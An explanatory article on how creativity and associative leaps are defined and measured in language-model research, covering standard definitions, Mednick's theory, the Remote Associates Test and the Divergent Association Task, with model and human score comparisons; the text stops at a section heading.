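# Can language models make creative associative leaps? How creativity is defined and measured in machine reasoning research

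## What researchers mean by creativity, association and a leap

An associative leap means finding a fitting link between ideas that people do not usually connect. Psychologists have long treated such leaps as part of human creativity and have built tests to elicit them. Computer scientists now give large language models many of the same tests, along with newer ones.

A leap differs from factual recall, which is the retrieval of a stored fact. "Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?" needs only recall of the answer, Mercury. "What links an old thermometer, the singer of Queen and the messenger of the Roman gods?" has the same answer, but the solver must both know about thermometers, rock music and mythology and notice that the metal, the singer and the god share a name. Whether a question requires a leap also depends on the solver, because someone who has already heard the second question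 and its answer can simply recall it.

A language model is a neural network, a large web of numerical connections, that produces text piece by piece. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the connections until the predictions fit a huge body of existing writing. The philosopher Langland-Hassan stresses in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* that the network stores statistical relationships between words, not files to cut and paste from. He is right about the mechanism, but models can still reproduce some well-known passages word for word.

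A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. On the harder Mercury question, it can list Roman gods and what thermometers contain, compare the lists and drop the candidates that don't fit.

### The standard definition and its gaps

Most research starts from what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012. Under this definition, something is creative if it is both original and effective, where "effective" can mean useful, fitting or correct. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. Both conditions are needed because nonsense can be original, as Kant remarked, and a correct sum is effective without being original. Despite the definition's name, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites one sample of psychology papers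 on creativity in which only 38% explicitly defined the term.

The definition also leaves open who decides what is creative. In one common method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, experts judge work in their own field, so painters rate paintings and published authors rate stories. The United States Patent Office instead requires that an invention not be obvious to a hypothetical person with ordinary skill in the field. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to give more varied answers, measures originality as distance from a reference set of responses and effectiveness as a quality score. These choices can change the result, since an answer far from one model's usual responses may be common among people.

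Some researchers think a definition of creativity needs more than originality and effectiveness. The psychologist Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, added surprise and wrote the definition as C = N × U × S, where creativity (C) depends on novelty (N), utility (U) and surprise (S), each running from 0 to 1. He multiplies the three because adding them would give absurd results. An aeroplane made of cinderblocks is highly novel but has no utility, so a sum would rate it as quite creative, while the product is zero. Different combinations can also produce the same score. An idea with novelty 0.5, utility 1 and surprise 0.5 scores 0.25, and so does one with novelty 1 and the other two at 0.5.

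Simonton uses an example from physics to show why he includes surprise as a third criterion. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the expected effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. The Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity both explain the result, with equivalent equations, so Simonton rates them equal in novelty and utility. But the contraction was a fix within classical physics, while Einstein dropped some of its premises, so his explanation ranks higher on surprise. On this view, an idea is less surprising the more it came from existing expertise. That is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has said what "ordinary skill" would be for a system trained on the published work of nearly every field.

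Other proposed additions concern the maker. Kim's scoring model for creative products starts with originality and utility, and allows surprise, intentionality and authenticity to be added when the purpose of an evaluation calls for them. Authenticity roughly means that a work expresses its maker's own values or experience. A grader who sees only a finished answer can estimate surprise, but has little evidence for judging intentionality or authenticity.

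### Boden's three types, and new to whom

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose account has been especially influential in research on computer creativity, says a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes types of creativity by how the surprise comes about.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Examples are Pegasus, a horse with wings, and Niels Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity works within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a set of elements with rules for arranging them, and finds something the rules already allowed. For example, Dickens called Scrooge a "squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", and the rules of English grammar allow anyone to string adjectives together this way. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that results that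 were impossible under the old ones become possible. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom.

An associative leap is a form of combinational creativity, the type that most creativity tests for language models target. A model could score very well on these tests without showing that it can transform a field.

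Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first. A student who works out for herself that free will might be compatible with determinism has had a creative idea, though philosophers have defended that view for millennia. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner explains that such cases count as creative because the person, like Newton, did not copy the idea.

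For language models, Albalak and colleagues choose the weaker standard, that an idea be new to its maker. They argue that historical novelty is nearly impossible to confirm outside special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics, whereas confirming novelty to a model requires only a record of that model's past behavior. This is practical but less strict than Boden's standard, because a record of what a model has written does not include what it has read. A sentence copied from an obscure web page would count as new, though it should fail Kronfeldner's test.

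### Many answers, one answer, and remote associations

The psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished two kinds of thinking. In divergent thinking, a person produces many different responses to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. In convergent thinking, a person finds the one response that fits several different clues, as in the harder Mercury question. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) describes the two as parts of a single process, in which a person generates many ideas and keeps the most suitable. The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich suspects that divergent thinking itself consists of several different mental processes. If so, a single score for it may mix several abilities.

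Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 associative theory tries to explain where remote ideas come from. Mednick defined creative thinking as combining associative elements in new ways that meet a requirement or are in some way useful. He added, "The more mutually remote the elements of the new combination, the more creative" the result (quoted in Scientific American's *The Controlled Chaos of Creativity*). In this theory, people differ in their associative hierarchies, the ranking of what a word brings to mind. According to Beaty, Silvia and Nusbaum's (2014) summary of the theory, people with steep hierarchies give the common associations first and soon run out, while people with flat ones keep producing remote associations.

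In an example with invented numbers, the cue word "table" might make a person with a steep hierarchy think first of "chair" 80 times in 100, "cloth" 12 times and something else 8 times. A person with a flat hierarchy might think first of "chair" 30 times, "cloth" 20, "food" 15 and "leg" 12, with the rest scattered. If both are asked what links "table" with "relay race", the person with the flat hierarchy has a fair chance of reaching the answer, "leg", while the other keeps coming back to "chair". Beaty, Kenett and colleagues (2022) describe the same idea in terms of memory, with activation spreading from one concept to others and creative thinking connecting weakly related concepts in a way that is both novel and appropriate.

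Evidence for the theory in people is mixed. Vitrano, Altarriba and Leblebici‐Basar (2021), in *Revisiting Mednick's (1962) Theory of Creativity with a Composite Measure of Creativity*, cite many supporting studies that measured creativity with the Remote Associates Test, a word puzzle that Mednick developed from the theory. That support is partly circular, since a test built to reward remote associations will favour people who have them. *Creative thinking from an information processing perspective* (2011) reports a more direct test, in which participants saw a word and then decided whether a string of letters was also a word. The first word had a weak, medium or strong association to the target. Under Mednick's theory, creative participants' flatter hierarchies should have narrowed the gap between how much strong and weak associations helped them. Instead, the first word helped creative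 participants less at every strength of association, which did not support the theory.

A language model's probabilities for the next word resemble one of Mednick's hierarchies, and a setting called temperature flattens or steepens them. If a flat hierarchy were enough for creativity, raising the temperature would make a model more creative. Dinu and colleagues set temperature, and a related setting that widens the choice of words, to the maximum on four models in a test of inventing words and figurative phrases. Two models scored higher overall and two scored lower. Four models are too few to settle the question, but the mixed result is what the standard definition of creativity would lead us to expect, because a flatter distribution makes remote words more likely whether or not they fit.

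### How metaphor and analogy link two domains

A good link needs more than distance. According to the structure-mapping theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner developed in the early 1980s, a person making an analogy matches the relations within two domains and ignores most of their surface features. In Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system, the Sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons, because in both systems a heavy centre attracts lighter bodies that go round it. The Sun's heat and colour don't matter. Gentner added that people prefer to carry over relations that are connected to each other, so "attracts" and "revolves around" count for more as a connected pair than as separate resemblances. People can then draw new inferences from the match. Someone who knows why planets stay in orbit can ask whether something similar holds electrons in place, and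 may find out where the analogy fails.

Metaphors often work the same way on a smaller scale. Dinu and colleagues give "fur missiles" as a new name for angry small dogs. The dog relates to an ankle as a missile relates to its target, because both are fast, aimed and hard to stop. The name is funny because missiles do not have fur. "Fur parliament" joins ideas at least as far apart, but no obvious relation carries over from parliaments to small dogs. A measure of distance alone could miss this difference between the two names.

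### Does it matter how the answer came about?

Suppose a reasoning model solves the harder Mercury question by running through ten thousand names and checking each against the three clues. A reader who sees only the answer may admire it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether it is creative.

The psychologist Teresa Amabile argues that creativity should be judged primarily by the product. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes her as saying that "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from". In her view, a product is creative if judges find it novel for its domain and appropriate to the task. A practical advantage is that the same blind grading can be used for people and machines. But Simonton points out that Amabile's 1983 definition also required the task to be heuristic rather than algorithmic, meaning that no set procedure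 leads to the answer. Even a view that puts the product first may therefore exclude a solver who mechanically works through a list.

The philosopher Berys Gaut makes the fullest case against counting mechanical search as creative. He argues that creativity requires flair, by which he means a relevant purpose, some skill or understanding, judgment in applying any rules, and the ability to evaluate the work. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, surveyed vastly more positions than any person could and picked the one most likely to win. Gaut considers this the epitome of uncreative chess, and thinks Kasparov had to play creatively because he could not survey so many positions.

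Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, replies that search and understanding are compatible, since a systematic search already requires some grasp of which options to try or what would count as success. Much machine search is also selective. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, uses one network to suggest promising moves and another to evaluate positions, then simulates games from a small share of the possibilities. Commentators thought no human would play its move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Lee called the program creative. Helliwell does not rest the case on that move, since AlphaGo still searches, and points instead to image generators that do not work by mechanical search.

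Helliwell's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the question one of degree rather than all or nothing. A solver who checks every noun in the dictionary against the clues has made no leap, while one who thinks of five candidates, including the answer, has mostly solved the problem before checking any of them. Researchers can sometimes count the candidates in a model's written working, but short working does not prove that the network did little searching internally.

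The standard definition also leaves out intention. Gaut imagines someone who knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original picture. The picture meets the definition, but few people would call the person creative. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, argue that creativity needs a process condition as well as a good product, partly because "creative" is a term of praise and people do not deserve praise for what they are not responsible for. Runco, one of the two psychologists behind the standard definition, concluded in 2023 that AI shows only "pseudo-creativity". Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, grants that following rules can be creative, but only where there is agency. On this argument, the rules that define generative AI model some functions of agency without producing actual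 agency.

On the other side, Langland-Hassan argues that an output can be unintended without being an accident. A guitar tuned to an open chord sounds harmonious when strummed because of its tuning. Training tunes a network in the same way that experience tunes a songwriter, whose best lines may come without any plan. Pearson and colleagues accept much of this but object that one good output could still be luck, or the first in a run of near-identical ones. They propose that calling something creative means saying that it has produced something novel and valuable and has the ability to do so again in a way that is not random. Stated intentions and repeated success are good evidence of this ability, but neither is necessary. On this view, a black box that kept producing masterpieces would be creative.

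Their account handles the spilled paint well, because the visitor could not repeat the feat. Their argument that ordinary usage has shifted toward their view is weaker. Part of their evidence is that the phrase "creative AI" has become more common in books and news, but they concede that some of those uses may come from writers who deny that AI is creative. Thomson-Jones can accept all of these counts, and every test score, and still say that agency is missing. Tests that grade answers can show whether a model succeeds repeatedly and on new material, but they can't settle whether creativity requires intention.

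### The terms of measurement

Much of the testing depends on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents a word or a text. A neural network computes these lists so that similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow from a common starting point, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Semantic distance, the difference in meaning between two words or texts, is usually one minus this cosine. For example, the toy embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4.

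Albalak and colleagues score a response's creativity by averaging this distance over a set of reference responses to the same prompt, then multiplying the average by a quality score between 0 and 1 from a separate model. As in Simonton's formula, the result is zero if either factor is zero. To test whole systems, they draw 64 responses per prompt and count those that are novel, good and different in meaning from one another. Their method, in which a second model writes a short prompt-specific text to guide the answering model, averaged 22.8 such responses, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that train the answering model directly. The gain is in varied, good and unusual answers, but the score does not measure whether any of them joins distant ideas.

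A model judge is a language model used to grade the answers of other models. It is cheap and fast, but it may be biased toward the kinds of answers those models produce. This bias could have affected the word-invention test by Dinu and colleagues, because its scoring tool drew on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. On a scale from 0 to 1, 24 language models averaged 0.52 and 24 students averaged 0.48. Given the possible bias, and because the students were writing in a second language, this small gap is weak evidence about how people and models compare in general.

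Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It lets a model recall an answer instead of making a leap, as the pub quiz did for the human solver. Langland-Hassan cites a study that used the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of tests whose tasks include listing unusual uses for an object. The best of eight GPT-4 sessions matched or beat the top scorer among 24 undergraduates on each of the three criteria. He relies on the absence of contamination, arguing that the prompts could not have been on the web because they are under copyright. But copyrighted text can still appear on the web and in training data, and a model can learn typical answers from discussions of similar tasks.

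A test is valid to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. Langland-Hassan argues that anyone who denies that GPT-4 is creative must hold that the Torrance tests are either invalid or valid only for people. He finds both positions awkward, but the second is quite ordinary. A mental arithmetic test, for example, measures a skill in schoolchildren but nothing useful in a pocket calculator. Dinu and colleagues left fluency, the number of ideas a person produces, out of their comparison for a similar reason, although it is a standard part of creativity scoring. A person's count depends largely on motivation, while a model will return as many answers as it is told to.

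## The Remote Associates Test: one word that links three

The Remote Associates Test is a set of short puzzles that each give three clue words and ask the solver for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese", which makes cottage cheese, Swiss cheese and cheesecake. A solver who starts from "cake" may think first of "birthday" or "chocolate", but neither goes with "cottage". Starting from "cottage" leads sooner to "cheese", which also fits the other two clues. For "cream", "skate" and "water", the answer is "ice". "Park" is a tempting mistake because it fits "skate" and "water", but it doesn't go with "cream".

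Sarnoff and Martha Mednick published the adult test in 1959 and again in 1962, to measure the remote associations central to Sarnoff Mednick's theory of creativity. It has two forms of 30 items each. People get 40 minutes, and their score is the number of correct answers. Mednick reported reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.91 in two groups of students. A reliability of 1 would mean that two halves of the test ranked people identically. High reliability shows that the items measure the same thing, but doesn't show that they measure creativity.

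The Mednicks' answers relate to their clues in several ways. "Match" links "same", "tennis" and "head" because it can mean "same", because people play tennis matches, and because "matchhead" is a word. Bowden and Jung-Beeman (2003), in *Normative data for 144 compound remote associate problems*, wanted more items and a more uniform task. In all 144 of theirs, the answer forms a compound word or common phrase with each clue. They also measured how many people solved each item within set time limits. *Analysis of English free association network reveals mechanisms of efficient solution* (2020) lists the 15-second results for 138 items, which vary widely:

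| Clues | Answer | Solved within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| cottage, swiss, cake | cheese | 96% |
| cream, skate, water | ice | 92% |
| rocking, wheel, high | chair | 80% |
| fish, mine, rush | gold | 63% |
| sense, courtesy, place | common | 54% |
| rain, test, stomach | acid | 22% |
| test, runner, map | road | 18% |

Vocabulary can't explain much of this spread. Most people who miss the last item surely know what a road test and a road map are, but they don't think of "road" in time. Diaz, Nelson and colleagues note in *The Impact of Adding a Fourth Item* that theories of the test differ on how much of the solving happens automatically, as activation spreads from the clues through memory. Common wrong words can also make a rarer correct word harder to find.

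### Solving the items by counting words

A program can solve many Remote Associates Test items without knowing what the words mean, by counting which words appear next to each other in a large body of text. For example, the answer to "fish", "mine" and "rush" is "gold", which forms a common word or phrase with each.

The program first lists every word that occurs beside each clue. "Fish" might give "gold", "cat" and "fried"; "mine" might give "gold", "coal" and "land"; and "rush" might give "gold", "hour" and "sugar". It then keeps only the words that appear on all three lists, in this case "gold". With enough text, "coal" may stay too, since the coalfish is a real fish and the phrase "coal rush" has probably appeared in print.

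Finally, the program ranks the remaining candidates by frequency. Suppose, with invented counts, that the text contains "goldfish" 500 times, "gold mine" 800 times and "gold rush" 300 times, but "coalfish" once, "coal mine" 900 times and "coal rush" twice. One simple method multiplies each candidate's three counts, which gives 120 million for "gold" and 1,800 for "coal". A program that used only the most frequent pairing would choose "coal", because "coal mine" appears more often than any "gold" pairing.

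*comRAT-C* (Olteteanu, 2015) presented an early solver of this kind. The solver used two-word sequences from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts, and solved 64 of Bowden and Jung-Beeman's 144 items (44%). Word frequency also helps to predict which items people find hard. The correlation between frequency and difficulty was between 0.3 and 0.52, depending on how long people had, so frequency accounts for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the differences in difficulty.

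A lookup table gets 44% on this creativity test, so a correct answer alone is not evidence of a creative leap. But Mednick could have replied that his theory predicts this result. If creative people succeed by using associations they have picked up from experience, a good record of associations should contain the answers.

The program doesn't share people's difficulty in getting past "birthday" to reach "cheese", because it reads the whole list at once. A strong wrong association doesn't hinder it, and a weak right one is enough as long as the pair occurs somewhere in the text. The same score could therefore reflect flexible memory search in a person but, in a program, mechanical search of the kind that Gaut refuses to call creative.

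### Creativity or verbal intelligence?

Psychologists argued about whether the test measures creativity long before computers could solve it. Mednick reported in 1962 that scores correlated at 0.70 with teachers' ratings of creativity in a small group of architecture students. Critics objected that nobody had shown that high scorers excelled in any particular subject. In 1971 Blaine Worthen and Philip Clark concluded that the test measured sensitivity to language rather than creative potential.

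They complained in part that many answers have no conceptual connection to the clues. "Soap" solves "opera", "hand" and "dish", but a soap opera has little to do with soap. "Fair" solves "way", "ground" and "weather", and means something different each time. These items mostly link words by spelling rather than by ideas, as an associative leap is supposed to do.

Worthen and Clark wrote a functional version of the test, in which the links depend on meaning, as with "bird" and "feather". Connell and Banks (2026), in *From Co-Occurrence to Creativity*, ran three experiments with 80, 80 and 60 people and found that measures of how often words occur together predicted performance on this version as well as on the original and compound versions. This problem is less serious than it may sound, because birds and feathers go together in the world, so people also mention them together, and no test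 built from words could fully separate links in the world from links in language.

The other criticism is that the test measures intelligence. Solving an item takes verbal knowledge and the ability to keep three requirements in mind, both of which also help on intelligence tests. In 2014 Christine Lee, Anne Corinne Huggins and David Therriault examined whether the test measures creativity or intelligence, and found evidence that it measures convergent thinking. The test may still measure part of creativity, since creative work needs both convergent and divergent thinking.

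Some overlap with intelligence is also normal for creativity tests. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, cite a correlation of up to 0.37 between general intelligence and tests of divergent thinking. They add that researchers who study people normally control for such abilities before claiming that a test measures creativity. This seems the right standard, and a demanding one for a test so dependent on language. Psychologists have largely stopped using the Remote Associates Test as a creativity test in its own right and now use it mainly to study insight, memory and problem solving.

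### How language models score

Early chatbots did poorly on this test. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave 22 items to two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 got between 9% and 45% right over four sessions, and GPT-4 got 50% and 59% in two. Speed gave no credit for a right answer with a wrong explanation. For "river", "note" and "account", one model correctly answered "bank", then justified it with "riverbank", "notebook" and "bank account". GPT-3.5 made 10 such errors in one session, so marking only the answers might have raised its score a great deal.

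Those errors have at least two possible explanations. The model may have memorised the answer, or the three clues together may have made "bank" the most probable next word without the model checking each pair. Speed did not consider contamination a major concern, partly because many of the tests are hard to find. That is less reassuring for this test, because Bowden and Jung-Beeman's items have been in print since 2003 and "cottage, swiss, cake" is a common example in articles about it.

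Schapiro and colleagues later gave 30 of Bowden and Jung-Beeman's items to about 50 models and asked for only the answer word. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.0%, far above Speed's figures for GPT-3.5, though the items and the model version may have differed as well as the marking. GPT-4 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.4 both scored 93.3%, and GPT-4.1 solved one more item, for 96.7%. These scores are too close to distinguish strong models from one another, but the test still identifies weak ones, such as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta that solved none. Across all the models, scores mostly rise with general ability.

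Scores also depend on the choice of items and instructions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 80.0% in that study but 48% on the 212 items in *CREATE* (2026), which ran the test as a side comparison for a new benchmark. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, scored 86% on the same 212 items. Its higher score may come partly from written reasoning, which lets a model list candidates and check them against each clue, much as Olteteanu's program does. But GPT-5-mini is also a newer model, and two scores aren't enough to separate these causes.

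*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines open models at an earlier stage, while they are still learning to predict text. The researchers took saved copies from different points in training and measured the probability each gave to possible answers. For "rocking", "wheel" and "high", the models gave "rock" a higher probability than "chair". In general, they gave higher probabilities to words that often occur near some of the clues than to the one word that fits all three, which is the "coal" mistake from the gold example. These models have learned a lot about which words occur together, but they do not reliably combine the three lists. They also have little training in following instructions, so some failures may come from misunderstanding the task.

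### Newly written items

The best protection against contamination is to write new puzzles. Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026) did this in October in *CREATE*, a separate work from the benchmark of the same name above. They had a Google model propose words with two distinct meanings, filtered the proposals by computer, and selected the final 155 puzzles by hand. In one, the answer linking "grasshopper", "sidecar" and "screwdriver" is "cocktail", because each is the name of one.

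Given 80 of these puzzles as text, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 90.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.8%. The other nine models, most of them smaller, solved between 31.3% and 63.8%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain scores this high on new puzzles, so the best models can find a word that links three clues.

It is less clear how much of a leap that takes. The puzzle is new, but it relies on the old fact that a screwdriver is a cocktail, and the three names must appear together on many cocktail lists, so a word-counting program might well solve it. The puzzles also differ from Bowden and Jung-Beeman's because most of the answers name a category or a whole that the clues belong to, so the scores can't show how much memorisation helped on the old items. Measuring that would require new compound-word items of known difficulty for people.

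The results also don't show that models beat people. Yang and colleagues tested 25 people, but only on a version that replaced each word with a picture of its other meaning, such as an insect for "grasshopper". People solved 22.8% of these puzzles within three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5% with a brief prompt and 52.5% with a prompt that explained the double meanings. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7.5% and 23.8% with the same prompts.

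Failing to identify the intended words explains only part of the drop from text to pictures. In 146 runs, a model correctly named all three words from the pictures, yet the models found the link in only 26% of those runs, compared with 53% when they were given the same words as text. Their wrong answers were also more literal than people's. For pictures of a spiral seashell, a bent elbow and a wagon wheel, one model answered "spiral" instead of "pasta". About 23% of the models' wrong answers just described what the photographs showed, compared with 9% of people's. Since the models had the relevant words in both conditions, the obvious meanings seem to have stopped them from finding the link. The Mednicks' test was meant to present people with this kind of obstacle.

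## The Divergent Association Task: naming unrelated words

In the Remote Associates Test, people look for one word that connects three others, whereas in the Divergent Association Task they name ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The psychologist Jay Olson based the latter on a childhood game, according to McGill University's *Measuring creativity, one word at a time*, and it takes about four minutes. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) gave it to 8,914 people for *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*. The reasoning behind it is close to Mednick's. "Cat" comes easily to someone who has just written "dog", and a person who can get past such closely related words may also reach more remote ideas when solving a real problem.

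Participants may use only single English nouns, with no proper names or technical terms, and they shouldn't just list objects they can see. A program then scores the first seven valid words, so up to three mistakes cost nothing. Seven words make 21 pairs. For each pair, the program computes the semantic distance from the two words' embeddings. The final score is 100 times the average distance:

score = 100 × mean of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs

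As a three-word example with invented numbers, suppose the cosine similarity is 0.80 between "cat" and "dog", 0.10 between "cat" and "thimble", and 0.15 between "dog" and "thimble". The distances are 0.20, 0.90 and 0.85, which average 0.65, for a score of 65. If "dog" is replaced with "justice", which has a similarity of 0.05 to "cat" and 0 to "thimble", the distances become 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and the score rises to 95.

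One related pair matters much less in a list of seven words. If its distance is 0.20 instead of 0.90, the score falls by 70/21, or about 3.3 points. That is still roughly half a standard deviation of human scores. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) found a human average of 76.95 with a standard deviation of 6.13 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*.

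Olson says the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity" (Medical Xpress, *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'*, 2021). The task doesn't directly test associative leaps, because a leap requires a fitting link between distant ideas, and the best answer here is a list of words with no links between them.

### Models against 100,000 people

The largest comparison of people and models on this task appeared in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026. Antoine Bellemare-Pepin, François Lespinasse and colleagues, including Olson, tested several language models against 100,000 people. They gave both the same instructions, prompted each model many times and scored all the lists the same way, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. GPT-4's average score was higher than the human average. But the more creative half of the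 people scored higher than every model, as The Brighter Side of News' *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds* reports, and the top tenth were further ahead.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because "more creative" means scoring higher on this same task. The top half of any group has a higher average than the whole group, so a model whose scores were distributed exactly like people's would also average below the top half. If scores follow a bell curve with Hubert and colleagues' standard deviation, the top half averages about 5 points above the mean and the top tenth about 11. Luck also widens the gap, because some people reach the top tenth with one unusually good list, while a model's average includes its bad lists.

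Newer models have closed much of this gap. Schapiro and colleagues report an average of 91.7 for GPT-5.4 and 78.4 for people. On the same bell-curve assumption, the top tenth of people would average about 89, which is below GPT-5.4's average. This estimate is rough because it combines an average from one sample with a spread from another. However, GPT-5.4 repeats many of the same words across lists.

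### Random words score higher still

A program can score high on the Divergent Association Task without any creative ability. In 2023, Honghua Chen and Nai Ding found that nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, generally scored higher than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle describe that result in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) and extend it to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Schapiro and colleagues also found that a simple program that picks distant words scored higher than the average person and the average model.

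Random words do well because the task rewards originality but not effectiveness, the other half of the standard definition of creativity. The words don't have to serve any purpose beyond being far apart in meaning. If that counted as effectiveness, a random draw would meet both halves of the definition.

Nakajima and colleagues tested each model at up to three temperatures and collected 500 lists at each one. They compared these lists with two baselines they considered non-creative. The first was 500 random draws of ten nouns from WordNet. The second was lists the same models produced when the researchers named the Divergent Association Task in the prompt and told them to maximise their score on it.

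Nakajima and colleagues also replaced the usual GloVe embeddings with SBERT, a neural network that depends less on word frequency. GloVe is built from counts of which words occur near each other, and it tends to place rare words too far from everything else. A random draw from a dictionary contains many rare words, so GloVe could give it an unfair advantage. Even with SBERT, no model family beat the random words at any temperature. For most families, naming the test produced higher scores than the ordinary instructions did.

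The random baseline had another advantage, though. The draw excluded proper names, phrases and numerals, but apparently not technical terms, which the instructions forbid. WordNet contains many of them. A baseline drawn from ordinary vocabulary would be fairer and might score lower.

The second baseline is a less convincing example of non-creative behaviour. A model that knows the name of the test still has to produce the words, and people also tend to do better when asked to be creative. The baseline does show how much the prompt's wording affects scores. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, found a similar effect in a different set of 14 models, where mentioning the test raised the average from about the 53rd to the 60th percentile of human scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 gained more than a standard deviation, while a small DeepSeek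 model got worse.

Random words score well on the task, but this matters less for people than for models. People can't easily pick words at random, because each word they write brings related words to mind. A high score therefore suggests that they have resisted those associations, which don't affect a random draw. A language model is somewhere in between, since its training makes "cat" more probable after "dog", but it may also have memorised a list of distant words. One good list would be enough for every attempt, because the question never changes.

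So a high score is not sufficient evidence of creativity. Differences between models' scores may still be meaningful, and Schapiro and colleagues found that the scores correlate with ratings of models' creative writing.

### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues tried to restore the missing half of the definition with a conditional version of the task. The model again names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, but each must also relate to a cue word. Schapiro and colleagues give an example answer for the cue "rock" that includes "guitar", "geology", "cradle" and "pebble". These words have little in common except their connection to "rock", so finding them is much closer to the associative leap that the original task leaves out.

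The test measures novelty and appropriateness. Novelty is the original score, the average distance between the words. Appropriateness is 100 times one plus the cosine between each word and the cue, averaged over the first seven valid words, so it runs from 0 to 200. Nakajima and colleagues used 539 different cues and compared the appropriateness of each model's words with that of randomly drawn nouns. If a model's words were clearly more appropriate than the random nouns, the model qualified and its final creativity score was its novelty alone.

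Smaller, faster models often scored higher than larger ones under this rule, so Nakajima and colleagues say that smaller families "often show the most creativity". The scoring explains much of this result. Every model passed the appropriateness test, so the ranking depended only on novelty. A model could raise its score by choosing words further from the cue, as long as they stayed clearly closer to it than random nouns did. The smaller models did roughly that, with more novelty and less appropriateness. When Nakajima and colleagues plotted novelty and appropriateness together, they found both small and large models among those that no other model beat on both measures.

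Schapiro and colleagues' scores for a different set of models, using the same measurements, show the effect of the rule and also an exception to the pattern:

| Model | Original task | Novelty with a cue | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.9 | 72.7 | 132.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 | 68.6 | 143.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.1 | 65.5 | 145.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 83.8 | 63.2 | 147.6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scores far below GPT-5.4 on the original task but above it on novelty when the task includes a cue. Within the GPT-5.4 family, however, novelty falls and appropriateness rises as models get smaller, the reverse of what Nakajima and colleagues found in older models. Size alone therefore doesn't explain their result.

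Part of the trade-off between the two measurements comes from geometry, because words that are all close to the cue can't be far from each other. If two words each have a cosine of *a* with the cue and share nothing else, the cosine between them is *a*², so their distance is 1 − *a*². GPT-3.5 Turbo's words have an average cosine of about 0.33 with the cue, which would give a novelty score of about 89. For GPT-5.4, the cosine is about 0.44 and the score would be about 81. Being closer to the cue should therefore have lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 8 points relative to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but it is only 4 points lower. This rough estimate suggests that, apart from their link to the cue, GPT-5.4's words have less in common with each other than GPT-3.5 Turbo's do.

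Nakajima and colleagues suggest that the training that makes models helpful and safe also makes their answers more predictable. As evidence, they note that raising the temperature hardly changed the novelty of answers from some larger models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but increased it for several smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. The models also differ in size, design and training data, and a proper test would compare versions of one model before and after this training.

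The ideal level of appropriateness is also unclear. Nakajima and colleagues asked 11 people, recruited from their lab and personal networks, to do the task for 70 of the cues. Many of the larger models stayed closer to the cue than these people did. But this is a weak human standard, because nine of the 11 were native Dutch speakers working in English, and two people given the same cue often differed a lot in novelty.

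### Chains of associations

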